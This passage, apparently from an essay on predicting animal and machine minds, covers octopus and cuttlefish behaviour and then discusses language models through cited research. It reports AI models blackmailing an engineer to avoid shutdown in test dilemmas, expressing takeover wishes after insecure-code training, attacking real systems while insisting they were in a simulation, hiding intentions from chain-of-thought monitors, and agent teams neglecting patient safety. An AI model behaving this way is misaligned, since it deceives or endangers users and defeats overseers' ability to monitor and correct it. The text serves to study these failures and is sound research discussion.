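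Only six octopuses met the conditions for the test, though. All six reacted, and the percentages come from repeated trials on them. It is also unclear what the octopuses felt. Cadete and Longo consider that an octopus might have a good system for defending its body but no experience of owning it. They lean towards some conscious awareness because the reaction required the animal to combine sight, touch and posture, and involved several kinds of behaviour at once. The answer matters less for prediction, because an observer can expect an octopus to defend a fake arm after matched strokes whichever view is right. Neither view lets her infer much about what it will do in other situations, such as feeding.

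### Waiting for a better meal

The best evidence on self-control in cephalopods comes from cuttlefish. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, Schnell and colleagues (2021) let them choose between eating a piece of king prawn at once and waiting for a live grass shrimp, which they preferred. The delay began at ten seconds and grew in steps of ten. All six cuttlefish waited at least some of the time, and their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, about as long as those of some large-brained vertebrates.

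The animals that waited longest also learned fastest in a second task, in which they had to associate a reward with a dark or a light marker and then switch when the researchers swapped the two. Humans and chimpanzees show the same link between self-control and learning. But a correlation across six animals could easily be due to chance. Two more cuttlefish refused to take part, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks*. If those two were also the least patient, the results overstate the species' patience.

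Schnell was surprised that an animal with an average lifespan of under two years was so choosy about food. Her team thinks cuttlefish benefit from waiting for good prey because they spend long periods camouflaged on the seabed and break cover only briefly to feed. If so, they have much the same ability to wait as a chimpanzee but evolved it for a different reason. An observer would then be wrong to assume that a cuttlefish will also show restraint when no prey is involved.

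Octopuses have other skills that their way of life wouldn't suggest. They can recognise individual people, a skill we might expect in animals that live in groups or keep one mate, but octopuses do neither. In 2010 Roland Anderson and colleagues at the Seattle Aquarium had one keeper feed eight giant Pacific octopuses regularly while another touched them with a bristly stick. Within two weeks all eight behaved differently towards the two keepers, who wore identical uniforms. Kieseler, Maechler and colleagues (2026), in *Octopus bimaculoides can learn to utilize a mirror to localize a reward*, report that three octopuses learned to find a reward they could see only in a mirror. Some climbed over the wall of the starting chamber to reach it, which suggests they had related the reflection to the layout of the tank.

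### A drug that acts on a shared molecule

Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen predicted that MDMA, the drug also known as ecstasy, would make octopuses more sociable, although most octopuses live alone and some eat each other. MDMA makes people feel unusually close to others. It acts largely on the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between neurons. Edsinger and Dölen based their prediction on their finding, reported in 2018, that the part of this protein to which MDMA binds is nearly the same in octopuses and humans.

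Edsinger and Dölen put each octopus in the middle of a tank with three chambers. One side chamber held an object, and the other held a male octopus inside a perforated container. After a dose of MDMA, the animals spent more time near the other octopus than they had the day before, and touched his container with the undersides of their bodies. The researchers concluded that the drug's social effects had persisted through at least 500 million years of separate evolution.

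In a commentary on *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior*, Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019) argue that the experiment can't support this. Only four octopuses received the drug in the main test, and no comparison group received a placebo, so something other than MDMA could have caused the change. Three of the four had already met other octopuses in an earlier test without the drug. They might have lost interest over repeated meetings and recovered it by the next day, or learned that an octopus in a container can't hurt them. Amodio and colleagues also noticed that these three animals had identical times in two supposedly separate trials. Edsinger and Dölen confirmed to them that they had used one trial twice without saying so in the paper. The touching needn't have been friendly either, since octopuses often explore objects with their undersides.

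The reasoning behind the prediction was still sensible. Octopus and human brains evolved separately, but they share some molecules inherited from a common ancestor. This is enough to predict that a drug will bind, but its effect on behaviour also depends on which neurons carry the protein it binds to and what those neurons connect to. These can differ greatly between species. In lobsters, for example, injecting serotonin produces the raised posture of a dominant animal, which does not suggest friendliness. An experiment with a placebo group and octopuses new to the tank would show whether the prediction about sociability was right.

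### Albert, Bertram and Charles

The most famous failure came from a method that worked on rats and pigeons, which will repeat an action for food for a long time. In 1959 Peter Dews of Harvard described trying to train three octopuses, Albert, Bertram and Charles, to pull a lever for small pieces of sardine. Albert and Bertram did roughly what Dews wanted, working the lever gently as they floated in the water.

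Charles braced some of his arms against the side of the tank, wrapped others round the lever and pulled hard. He bent it several times and broke it on the eleventh day, which ended the experiment early. He also kept trying to drag the lamp above the tank into the water. In a passage that kingcnut quotes, Dews adds that Charles spent much of his time with his eyes above the surface, squirting water at anybody who approached.

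Charles might have had an unpredictable mind, or Dews's experiment might not have suited an octopus. Roger Hanlon and John Messenger, who wrote a standard book on cephalopod behaviour, thought the lever required an unnatural action. In *Octopuses*, an extract from *Other Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2017) doubts this, because octopuses learn to unscrew jars, and one has opened a jar from the inside. He suspects the task was dull. An octopus eats each item of food slowly and probably can't stuff itself, so another scrap of sardine may have less appeal than a lamp it can haul back to its den.

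Later experiments mostly support the view that task design matters. King, in *An apparatus for operant conditioning of Octopus cyaneus Gray*, had success with a task in which the octopus put an arm into a tube. When the octopus paused, it was eating prawn it had hoarded. Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016), in *Pull or Push?*, gave seven octopuses an L-shaped container of food that they had to pull and push through a tight hole in a partition. All seven solved every version of the puzzle, including one with an opaque barrier and one in which the container started at a random angle. They slowed down whenever the task changed, but soon sped up again.

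Octopuses' performance also depends on how researchers signal a mistake. Bublitz, Dehnhardt and Hanke (2021), in *Reversal of a Spatial Discrimination Task in the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)*, trained octopuses to choose the left or right side for food. With food as the only feedback, most didn't learn the task. When the researchers added a visual signal for wrong choices, the octopuses learned within a few sessions and then adjusted when the correct side was switched several times. Someone who had seen only the first version would have badly underestimated them, as people did with dogs and hidden objects.

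However, better tasks don't remove all the differences between individuals. In an earlier experiment on reversals with visual cues, one octopus completed four reversals, another completed one, and two completed none. *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* (2017) calls such performance "highly individual" and suggests inheritance, personality and past experience as possible reasons. The animals' pasts were unknown because researchers couldn't yet rear common octopuses in aquariums and had to catch them in the wild.

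Three octopuses are too few to show how unusual Charles was. If one octopus in three behaved like him, a laboratory with three animals would have about a 30% chance of getting none that did. Dews could have had three animals like Albert and reported that octopuses readily learn to use levers. His results could be explained by a badly chosen task combined with real variation between animals, and neither would make octopuses unpredictable in principle. For example, after watching Charles for a few days, anyone could have predicted that he would squirt visitors.

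### Short and mostly solitary lives

The intelligent vertebrates in the earlier cases mostly grow up slowly, live for many years and interact constantly with others of their kind, which gives them time to learn and companions to learn from. Most octopuses live only a year or two and spend nearly all of that time alone. A mother guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch, so the young grow up without parents.

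In *Grow smart and die young* (2019), Piero Amodio, Nicola Clayton and colleagues suggest that modern cephalopods became intelligent and stayed short-lived because their ancestors lost their outer shells. Without a shell, an animal can hunt in more places but is much easier to eat, so natural selection favoured flexible ways of hiding, escaping and finding food. Heavy predation also favoured animals that bred early, since few would survive to breed late.

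This is a hypothesis about the distant past, and soft bodies leave few fossils to test it with. But the way of life it is meant to explain still matters for predicting what an octopus will do. A dog wants company, and a raven keeps track of allies and rivals. An octopus probably has little use for company or allies, apart from mating, and it has good reason to fear other octopuses. Some species are more sociable, and Godfrey-Smith has studied a site off Australia where many octopuses live close together, but these are exceptions. A keeper who offers an octopus attention as a reward, or takes its approach for affection, is assuming a motive it may not have.

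Octopuses are also a poor test of architecture alone, because they differ from humans in architecture, motives and upbringing. When a forecast about them fails, any of the three could be responsible. Successful forecasts are more informative. The rubber-arm prediction held despite all three differences, so none of them rules out a correct forecast about a well-chosen function.

A story from Jean Boal, a cephalopod researcher known for her caution, shows how hard it is to read an octopus's motives. She walked along a row of tanks, giving each octopus a piece of thawed squid, which octopuses like less than crab. When she returned to the first tank, the octopus was still holding its squid. Watching her all the way, it moved slowly to the outflow pipe and pushed the squid down the drain. Most people would take this as a complaint about the food, because that is what they would mean by it. To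 know whether the octopus meant anything, we would need to know how often octopuses drop unwanted food down drains when nobody is there.

### Keeping an octopus in its tank

Aquarium staff have had to plan for octopuses for some 150 years. In 1875 Henry Lee described how lumpfish kept disappearing from a tank at the Brighton aquarium, until one morning the staff found the octopus in the tank with the remaining fish. Many aquariums now tell a version of this story in which the octopus returns to its own tank before dawn. Llerena (2024), in *An Aquarist's Comprehensive Guide to Octopus Husbandry*, takes the stories to show that octopuses time their trips so that their keepers won't notice.

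A simpler explanation is that leaving the water seems to be normal behaviour for some species, as Wood (2004) notes in a paper on escapes that retells the Brighton case. Godfrey-Smith similarly compares neighbouring tanks to tide pools. An octopus that hunts at night and returns to its den would leave the same evidence in an aquarium without intending to deceive anyone.

He finds it more impressive that captive octopuses seem to escape at the very moment when nobody is looking. David Scheel, a biologist who works with them full-time, has the same impression. Noticing when it is being watched would help an animal that has to slip away from predators. But the impression could be partly an illusion, because keepers put back an octopus they see climbing out, so the escapes that succeed are mostly those that nobody saw begin. A camera that recorded every attempt, along with where the keeper was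 looking, could separate the two explanations. The keeper has to take precautions either way. If the octopus does respond to being watched, its behaviour in front of her is a poor guide to what it does at night, just as a dog may behave differently around forbidden food when nobody is watching.

Aquariums therefore rely mainly on the tank to contain octopuses, much as zoos rely on mesh to contain adult chimpanzees. An octopus has no hard parts except its beak, so it can squeeze through a hole only slightly larger than one of its eyes. It is also strong enough to push aside a loose lid, as Wood's paper notes. Keepers fasten or weigh down the lid and cover the pipes, and some line the rim with artificial turf, which suckers don't grip well. In 2016 an octopus called Inky got out through a gap at the top of his tank in the National Aquarium of New Zealand, crossed the floor and apparently reached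 the sea through a drainpipe.

*Curious Octopus Floods Aquarium* (Dell'Amore, 2009) reports that an octopus in Santa Monica took apart a valve at the top of her tank and released at least 200 gallons of seawater into nearby exhibits and offices. She stayed in the tank. Nobody can say whether she was trying to escape, exploring or just pulling at something loose, but the remedy in each case is to put the valve out of reach. A great advantage of containment is that it can work even when the keeper doesn't understand the animal's motives.

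Much of what keepers know about octopuses comes only from records of past behavior. Wood's paper includes a survey of people who worked with 25 octopus species, and it found that some species were much more likely to escape than others. A keeper can use that finding to choose a species or a lid without knowing why the species differ. Records of individual octopuses help too. At the University of Otago in New Zealand, one octopus squirted the same member of staff whenever she walked behind its tank. No one knew why, but she could be fairly sure it would happen again. An octopus there also learned to put out the lights by squirting the bulbs, which became expensive, and the laboratory eventually returned it to the sea.

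But these records are much shorter than those on ravens, because even a giant Pacific octopus usually lives for only three to five years. Octopuses also stop eating near the end of their lives and may wander in the open, so the habits a keeper has learned may no longer apply.

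## Language models, built unlike brains but trained on human writing

Unlike an octopus, a language model has no biological neurons. It is a large set of numbers that a computer combines, layer after layer, to estimate which token probably comes next in a text. Its architecture is very different from a brain's, and its training resembles neither evolution nor childhood. But it learns mostly from human writing, including arguments, jokes, confessions and lies.

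Researchers at two leading AI companies drew nearly opposite lessons from this combination. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, recommends reasoning about an AI assistant much as one would about a human character. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than ours. We therefore can't assume that it follows human principles, or that it would apply them to new situations as a person would.

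### An author and its characters

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. To do this well, it has to keep track of the people in the text. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. A model can continue the story plausibly only if it accounts for what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues use the word "persona" for a character that a model learns to portray. A persona has traits and aims, and may be a real person, a fictional one or a fictional AI.

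A pre-trained model can already act as a crude assistant if developers give it a transcript in which a user asks an assistant for help and let it write the assistant's next reply. The second stage, post-training, adjusts the model to make those replies more helpful and less harmful. According to the persona selection model, post-training mostly picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many the model could already portray.

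The network is then something like an author, and the Assistant is a character in its story. Asking what Hamlet wants helps readers follow the play, and asking what the Assistant wants can help people predict what it will do, though it may make no sense to ask what the network wants. For example, someone who knows that Claude's Assistant prefers not to answer harmful requests can predict that it would also object to being retrained to answer them.

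This is close to prediction by simulation, except that the observer imagines a character from the training text instead of herself. In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal and let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Few people would guess that goal by imagining themselves in Claude's place, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it. But paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, so a reader of that literature might well have predicted it.

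Sometimes the character is too human. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws in response to simple programming requests. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow fault makes a model misaligned much more broadly. A model is misaligned when its aims or behavior conflict with what its developers intended.

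The persona selection model explains this as an inference about what sort of character would give such an answer to such a request. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model initially treats the Assistant as 98% likely to be honest and competent and 2% likely to be malicious. An honest character writes an unrequested security flaw into 1% of its answers, and a malicious one into 50%. After one flawed answer, the weight on the malicious character is 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.0100 and the weight on the honest one is 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098. The probability of malice has risen from 2% to just over 50%, and a malicious character will behave badly in other conversations too.

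Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security. Both characters would probably supply it, so the flawed answer gives almost no evidence of which one is speaking, and the probability of malice stays near 2%. Inoculation prompting uses this idea. Developers add such a request to the training examples, and models trained on the same insecure code then do not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

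Training doesn't literally do this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think the claim that post-training only reweights characters in this way is somewhat too strong. But there is evidence of something similar inside the models. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that grew stronger when training had made the model misaligned. The pattern also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, and the researchers could increase or reduce the bad behavior by strengthening or weakening the pattern.

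This is good evidence for the mechanism, but weaker evidence that people can use it to forecast behavior. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers, even though the general idea of models as simulators of characters dates from 2022 or earlier. Choosing the right character is much easier after seeing the result. Somebody who inserts security flaws may be malicious, sarcastic or careless, and an observer who assumed carelessness would have predicted sloppy work, not threats against humanity.

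### Whether the character explains everything

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant character explains, and they describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which has alien aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. On the router view, which falls in between, a simple mechanism chooses which character to portray, and its choices can serve an aim that none of the characters has.

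The paper's example of a router matters for oversight. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to portray a lying Alice. Or it might learn a router that selects Alice most of the time and switches to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know who won, so the system deceives its users although neither character is lying.

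In one experiment, preferences like the Assistant's appeared in text the model wrote as the user. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flipped a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. When the model continued the message, the coin came up heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the experiment, the same model before post-training typically gave the two results about equal chances. This result could be explained by the network's own preference, on the shoggoth view, or by the Assistant's traits leaking into other characters, on the operating-system view. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle which view is right.

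Marks and colleagues expect the character to explain a lot mainly because training tends to reuse what is already there. Evolution turned the forelimb of an early vertebrate into wings, flippers and hands without building each from scratch. Likewise, a network that can already portray people pursuing goals has little need to develop a separate way of pursuing them. This argument weakens as post-training grows, because longer training has more opportunity to build something new. They say the model did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training expanded a great deal, but this is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

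Language models also make mistakes that no human character would, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 while handling advanced mathematics well. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the limits of the model as author, rather than to the character it writes, just as a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will write characters who believe it too. This explanation is reasonable, but it lets the theory explain almost any strange error, and an overseer needs to anticipate errors from either source.

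Pachocki worries instead that a good character may not survive further training. If developers train a model with generally well-meaning thoughts hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend those thoughts to suit the goals. He believes this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) describes a case that seems to fit. Anthropic had told Claude models that they were working in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error let them reach real organizations' systems. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Making the truth clearer did not reliably stop the attacks.

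People also talk themselves into convenient beliefs, so an overseer who knew about human rationalization might have suspected this problem. The case supports Pachocki's claim that hard training can undermine good values, but it is weak evidence that the resulting failures will look alien. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Both allow that heavy training could make a model less like the characters it learned from, and they differ mainly over how far this has gone. Some plans for brain-like AI would build in human-like drives, but nobody did this for language models, so any motives they have depend on what training produced.

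### Where people expect a model to succeed

Users predict how a language model will perform every time they decide which questions to trust it with. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make these predictions. They use the term "human generalization function" for the way people infer, from a model's answer to one question, how it will do on another.

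Researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimates. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people left their estimates unchanged. The revisions they did make followed fairly consistent patterns, and wrong answers seemed to change their estimates more than right ones.

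A model's usefulness then depends on which questions people choose to give it:

performance = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here f is the model and x is a question. The term h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions that are x, and it depends on f because people choose their questions based on what they think the model can do. The term t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over all questions. An ordinary benchmark works the same way but uses one fixed mix of questions for every model.

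Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a better model can give worse results. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that A is good only for arithmetic. She sees B solve a hard calculus problem and concludes that it can do all mathematics. The percentages below assume that she asks B equal numbers of each kind of question.

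| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | right | right |
| Single-variable calculus | wrong | wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | wrong | right |
| Score on a test with equal numbers of each | 33% | 67% |
| What the user asks | arithmetic only | equal numbers of each |
| Score on what the user asks | 100% | 67% |

Her inference would be sound if B were human, because students learn single-variable calculus first. It fails because B's abilities don't follow the order in which humans learn.

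Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well eight models of the time matched people's expectations. GPT-4 came first when users were willing to rely on any answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right. It came last when they required 99%, which suggests that its abilities led people to trust it too much where errors were serious. However, the scores at 99% ranged only from GPT-4's 0.379 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. The expectations also came from a statistical model of the survey answers, not from people using these systems. Today's models make far fewer mistakes, so the rankings are of historical interest, but the same reasoning applies to any model whose abilities are uneven in ways people don't expect.

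Fluent writing may encourage such overconfidence. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind humanlike sentences, as people see faces in clouds. They suggest that knowing one is talking to a computer may not prevent it.

### Errors on abstract puzzles

By the standard of signature testing, errors reveal more than scores. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared the errors people and machines made on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The answers came from more than 1,700 people and two openly available models,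 Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the latter run at three levels of reasoning effort.

LeGris and colleagues looked for the rule that might lie behind a wrong answer by starting with a short computer program that solves the puzzle correctly. They used a language model to generate small edits to the program, and kept an edited version only if it produced exactly the same wrong answer. They found such a version for about half of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the machine errors.

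People and models made similar mistakes. Both tended to use rules that were simpler than the correct one, and often settled for a rule that fitted only some of the examples. The most common error for both was basing a choice on the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. The models simplified more at lower reasoning effort, as people might when they are in a hurry.

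LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by the operations in the reconstructed programs. Shown one error of each kind, the classifiers would correctly pick out the machine's 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the two setups that solved more puzzles than people did, that fell to between 57% and 63%, which was not reliably better than guessing. Those setups also made fewer errors, so the classifiers had less to learn from.

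This evidence of likeness is weaker than it looks, because the method favours finding likeness. It can reconstruct only errors that are a few edits away from the correct rule, so it leaves out the stranger half of the errors, where people and machines might differ most. The classifiers also used rather crude descriptions of the programs.

More importantly for an overseer, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. People's success rates correlated with each model's at only 0.30 to 0.34, whereas the models' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Someone who knows human reasoning could make a decent guess at what kind of mistake a model will make, but she would be much worse at guessing on which tasks it will make them. Knowing which tasks matters more if she has time to check only a tenth of the model's work, and another model's record would be a better guide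 to that than her own sense of what is difficult.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* that matching choices can also come from different processes. They had 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models play games that reward guessing an opponent's next move. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash earned far less. Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 when they instructed it to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, yet its predictions were worse than chance. A person who earned more after being told to predict her opponent's moves would presumably be predicting them fairly well.

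### Responsibility in teams of agents

Human psychology also suggests how groups of models might behave. In the 1960s, John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when they believe others are present. Part of the explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander feels less responsible because somebody else could act. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file system.

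In their main task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch 27, and treating only those 27 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients and would miss at least half of the cases.

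Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one managing the project and eight each programming one part. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Neither a model's record when working alone nor its gap on one task reliably predicted how a team of its copies would behave on another task.

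The transcripts were consistent with diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers controlled for these three behaviors. But another AI model judged the transcripts with information about how each run had turned out, which may have biased its judgements even though it had to quote evidence for them. In the news task, these behaviors explained much less of the gap.

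Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility also failed to close the gap. The most effective remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. First-aid courses similarly advise pointing at one bystander and telling that person to call an ambulance.

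So human psychology correctly indicated the direction of the effect and a useful remedy, but it couldn't have indicated the effect's size. The cause may also differ from the human one. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent asked to write one part of a program may leave the rest alone because that was its assignment, not because it expects somebody else to step in. Srinivasan and colleagues note that this can be sensible behavior. They tested only Claude models, and no human teams did the same tasks for comparison.

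### Training a character

If an assistant is something like a human character, teaching it good values in one setting should improve its behavior in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested models in fictional dilemmas where earlier models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehavior on this test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

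Training directly on scenarios like those in the test worked less well, because it improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a digest of recent research, adds that such training makes the test less informative.

What a model learns from examples of good behavior can depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both identical training in good behavior. The models ended up with different values. This fits the persona view, since the same good behavior can be evidence of different characters.

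Marks and colleagues cited an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AIs to the pre-training text shifted a model's later behavior in the same direction. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training another model on the same kind of documents. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained on reasoning. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about good AIs scored about the same as those trained on documents about bad ones.

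These results don't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that training can carry over to distant situations but didn't show that it usually does. But the results mean that developers can't treat a model's good conduct in one setting as proof of good character, and have to test it in settings its training didn't cover.

### Concepts without human counterparts

Pierucci and colleagues propose that language models may use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. Researchers might be able to locate such a representation, switch it on and off, and measure its effects without being able to say what it means. This would challenge the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that people could understand the causes of a model's behavior once they found them.

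Part of their case is a counting argument. Any way of dividing a network's internal states into two groups is a possible distinction, and there are vastly more of these than anyone could describe briefly. A toy network with ten on/off units has 2^10 = 1,024 states, which can be divided into two groups in 2^1,024 ways, a number with 309 digits. The same count applies to a row of ten light switches, so it shows only that indescribable distinctions are possible. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any of them.

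Their point about how researchers search is stronger. Most methods for studying a network's internals begin with a human concept, such as deception or refusal, and look for the activity that goes with it. These methods will find familiar concepts whether or not the network also contains unfamiliar ones. Marks and colleagues concede a similar problem with their own evidence, because the representations easiest to interpret may be the ones models adopted from human text.

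The proposal has not yet been demonstrated, and Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples, such as a single representation that responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising cadence in music and a late twist in a computer program. The closest real evidence, from earlier experiments by other researchers, is weaker. Agents that had learned to communicate in human language drifted away from it when further training rewarded them only for succeeding at a shared task. This shows that a code can become hard to read, but not that it can express an idea people couldn't have. Even if separate networks converged on the same representations, it would be unclear whether people could understand them.

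Overseers could make some use of a representation without understanding it. If a pattern of activity reliably came before harmful actions, a monitor could raise an alarm whenever it appeared, just as staff at the University of Otago knew which colleague the octopus would squirt without knowing why. But overseers would first need to have seen enough harmful actions to identify the pattern.

### Reading a model's reasoning

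Modern models usually write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called the chain of thought, gives overseers a record that no animal's keeper has. OpenAI has bet mainly on reading it to check its models. If developers reward a model only for its results, training gives it no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. If they also punished bad thoughts, the model might just learn to stop writing them down. OpenAI therefore tries not to train on the reasoning. It also hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid future pressure to make the text presentable.

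Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And they can do more without writing anything down.

The written reasoning can also mislead. After the incident with the supposed simulation, Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude believed from its chain of thought alone. Pierucci and colleagues report weak evidence, from Anthropic's study of the models' internals, that some of the models' statements were more confident than their internal state or inconsistent with it.

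Pachocki hopes to supplement the written reasoning with monitors that read a network's internal activity directly. Marks and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about such monitors because they expect a deceptive Assistant to use much the same representations that the network uses for deceptive people in the training text. A monitor built on those representations might catch Alice lying, but it would probably miss the switch to Bob.

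## Vision networks trained to resemble the primate brain

Researchers can take two copies of the same artificial network, train one to be more like a brain, and compare the two. None of the animal cases allows such a clean comparison, because researchers can't give a crow a layered cortex to find out whether people would then predict it better. Most of this work is about vision, because neuroscientists understand object recognition in primates better than planning or decision-making.

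The networks name the object in a picture. Many are convolutional networks, which scan the picture with small filters, layer after layer, in a design loosely inspired by the visual system. In primates, recognising objects depends on a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream. It begins with V1, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges, continues through areas such as V4, and ends in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where activity depends more on which object is in view.

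Much of the interest in brain-like networks comes from adversarial images, which are pictures altered imperceptibly in ways that make image-recognition networks fail. Someone who knows how a network's output depends on each pixel can work out which changes will cause an error. An overseer can't anticipate these failures by looking at the picture, because she can't see the changes. Researchers call a network robust if it still classifies such pictures correctly. The changes don't fool people, so a network that processed pictures as people do should be robust too.

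### How to measure likeness

Researchers often measure a network's similarity to the brain by how well it predicts neural recordings. They show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, then fit a weighted combination of the network's units to each neuron's responses. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) used 102 V1 neurons and 450 pictures, fitting the weights on nine tenths of the pictures and testing them on the rest. Across 30 networks, those that predicted the neurons' responses better also tended to withstand weak adversarial attacks better (a correlation of 0.85).

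Even good networks leave most of the variation in these neurons unexplained. A high score can also mislead, because the fitting picks out the useful units and ignores the others. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider it unclear whether high scores on natural images mean that a network and a brain work in the same way (*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*).

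Another approach compares judgements of similarity. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the others. A network encodes each picture as a list of numbers, so researchers can calculate which two lists are most alike and count the third picture as the network's choice. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time.

A third measure, error consistency, asks whether a person and a network go wrong on the same pictures. Simply counting how often they are both right or both wrong won't do, since two observers who are nearly always right will agree most of the time whatever their methods. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

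κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person gets 90 of 100 pictures right and a network gets 80. If their errors are unrelated, we should expect both to be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so chance agreement is 74%. The table shows what kappa would be if the person and the network shared more or fewer errors.

| Both wrong | Both right | Agreement | κ |
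|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70% | −0.15 |
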